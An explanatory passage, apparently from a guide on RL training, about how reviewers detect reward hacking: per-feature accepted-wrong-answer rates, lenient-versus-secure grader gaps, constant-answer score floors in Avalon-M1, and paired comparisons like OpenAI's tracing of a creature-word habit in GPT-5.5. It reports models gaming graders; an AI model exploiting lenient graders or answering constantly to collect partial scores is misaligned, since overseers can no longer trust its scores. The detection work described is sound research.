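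Separate rates of accepted wrong answers for each feature are more informative than the overall rate. If a shortcut works on 2 percent of problems and the grader goes from accepting 5 percent of the wrong answers there to accepting all of them, the rate for those problems rises by 95 points. The overall rate rises by only about 2 points, assuming wrong answers are equally common on all problems.

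EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tracked the gap between a lenient grader's scores and a more secure grader's scores during training. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the responses that contributed to the gap were honest attempts at programs with bugs that the lenient grader's tests had missed, so someone still has to read a sample of the responses to find out what the policy has learned.

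Unusual patterns in the scores can also suggest where to look. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained in 147 environments, lists "constant-answer floors" among its reward hacks. These are scores a policy can earn by giving the same answer every time. If many rollouts on different problems earn exactly the same partial score, a reviewer should check whether their answers are also the same.

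Once a reviewer suspects a particular feature, the best test is to compare responses to the same problem with and without it, so that difficulty is the same for both. OpenAI found the source of the goblins this way, by comparing how each reward scored responses with and without the creature words. It then removed the reward that favored those words and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it still had the habit when employees began testing it.
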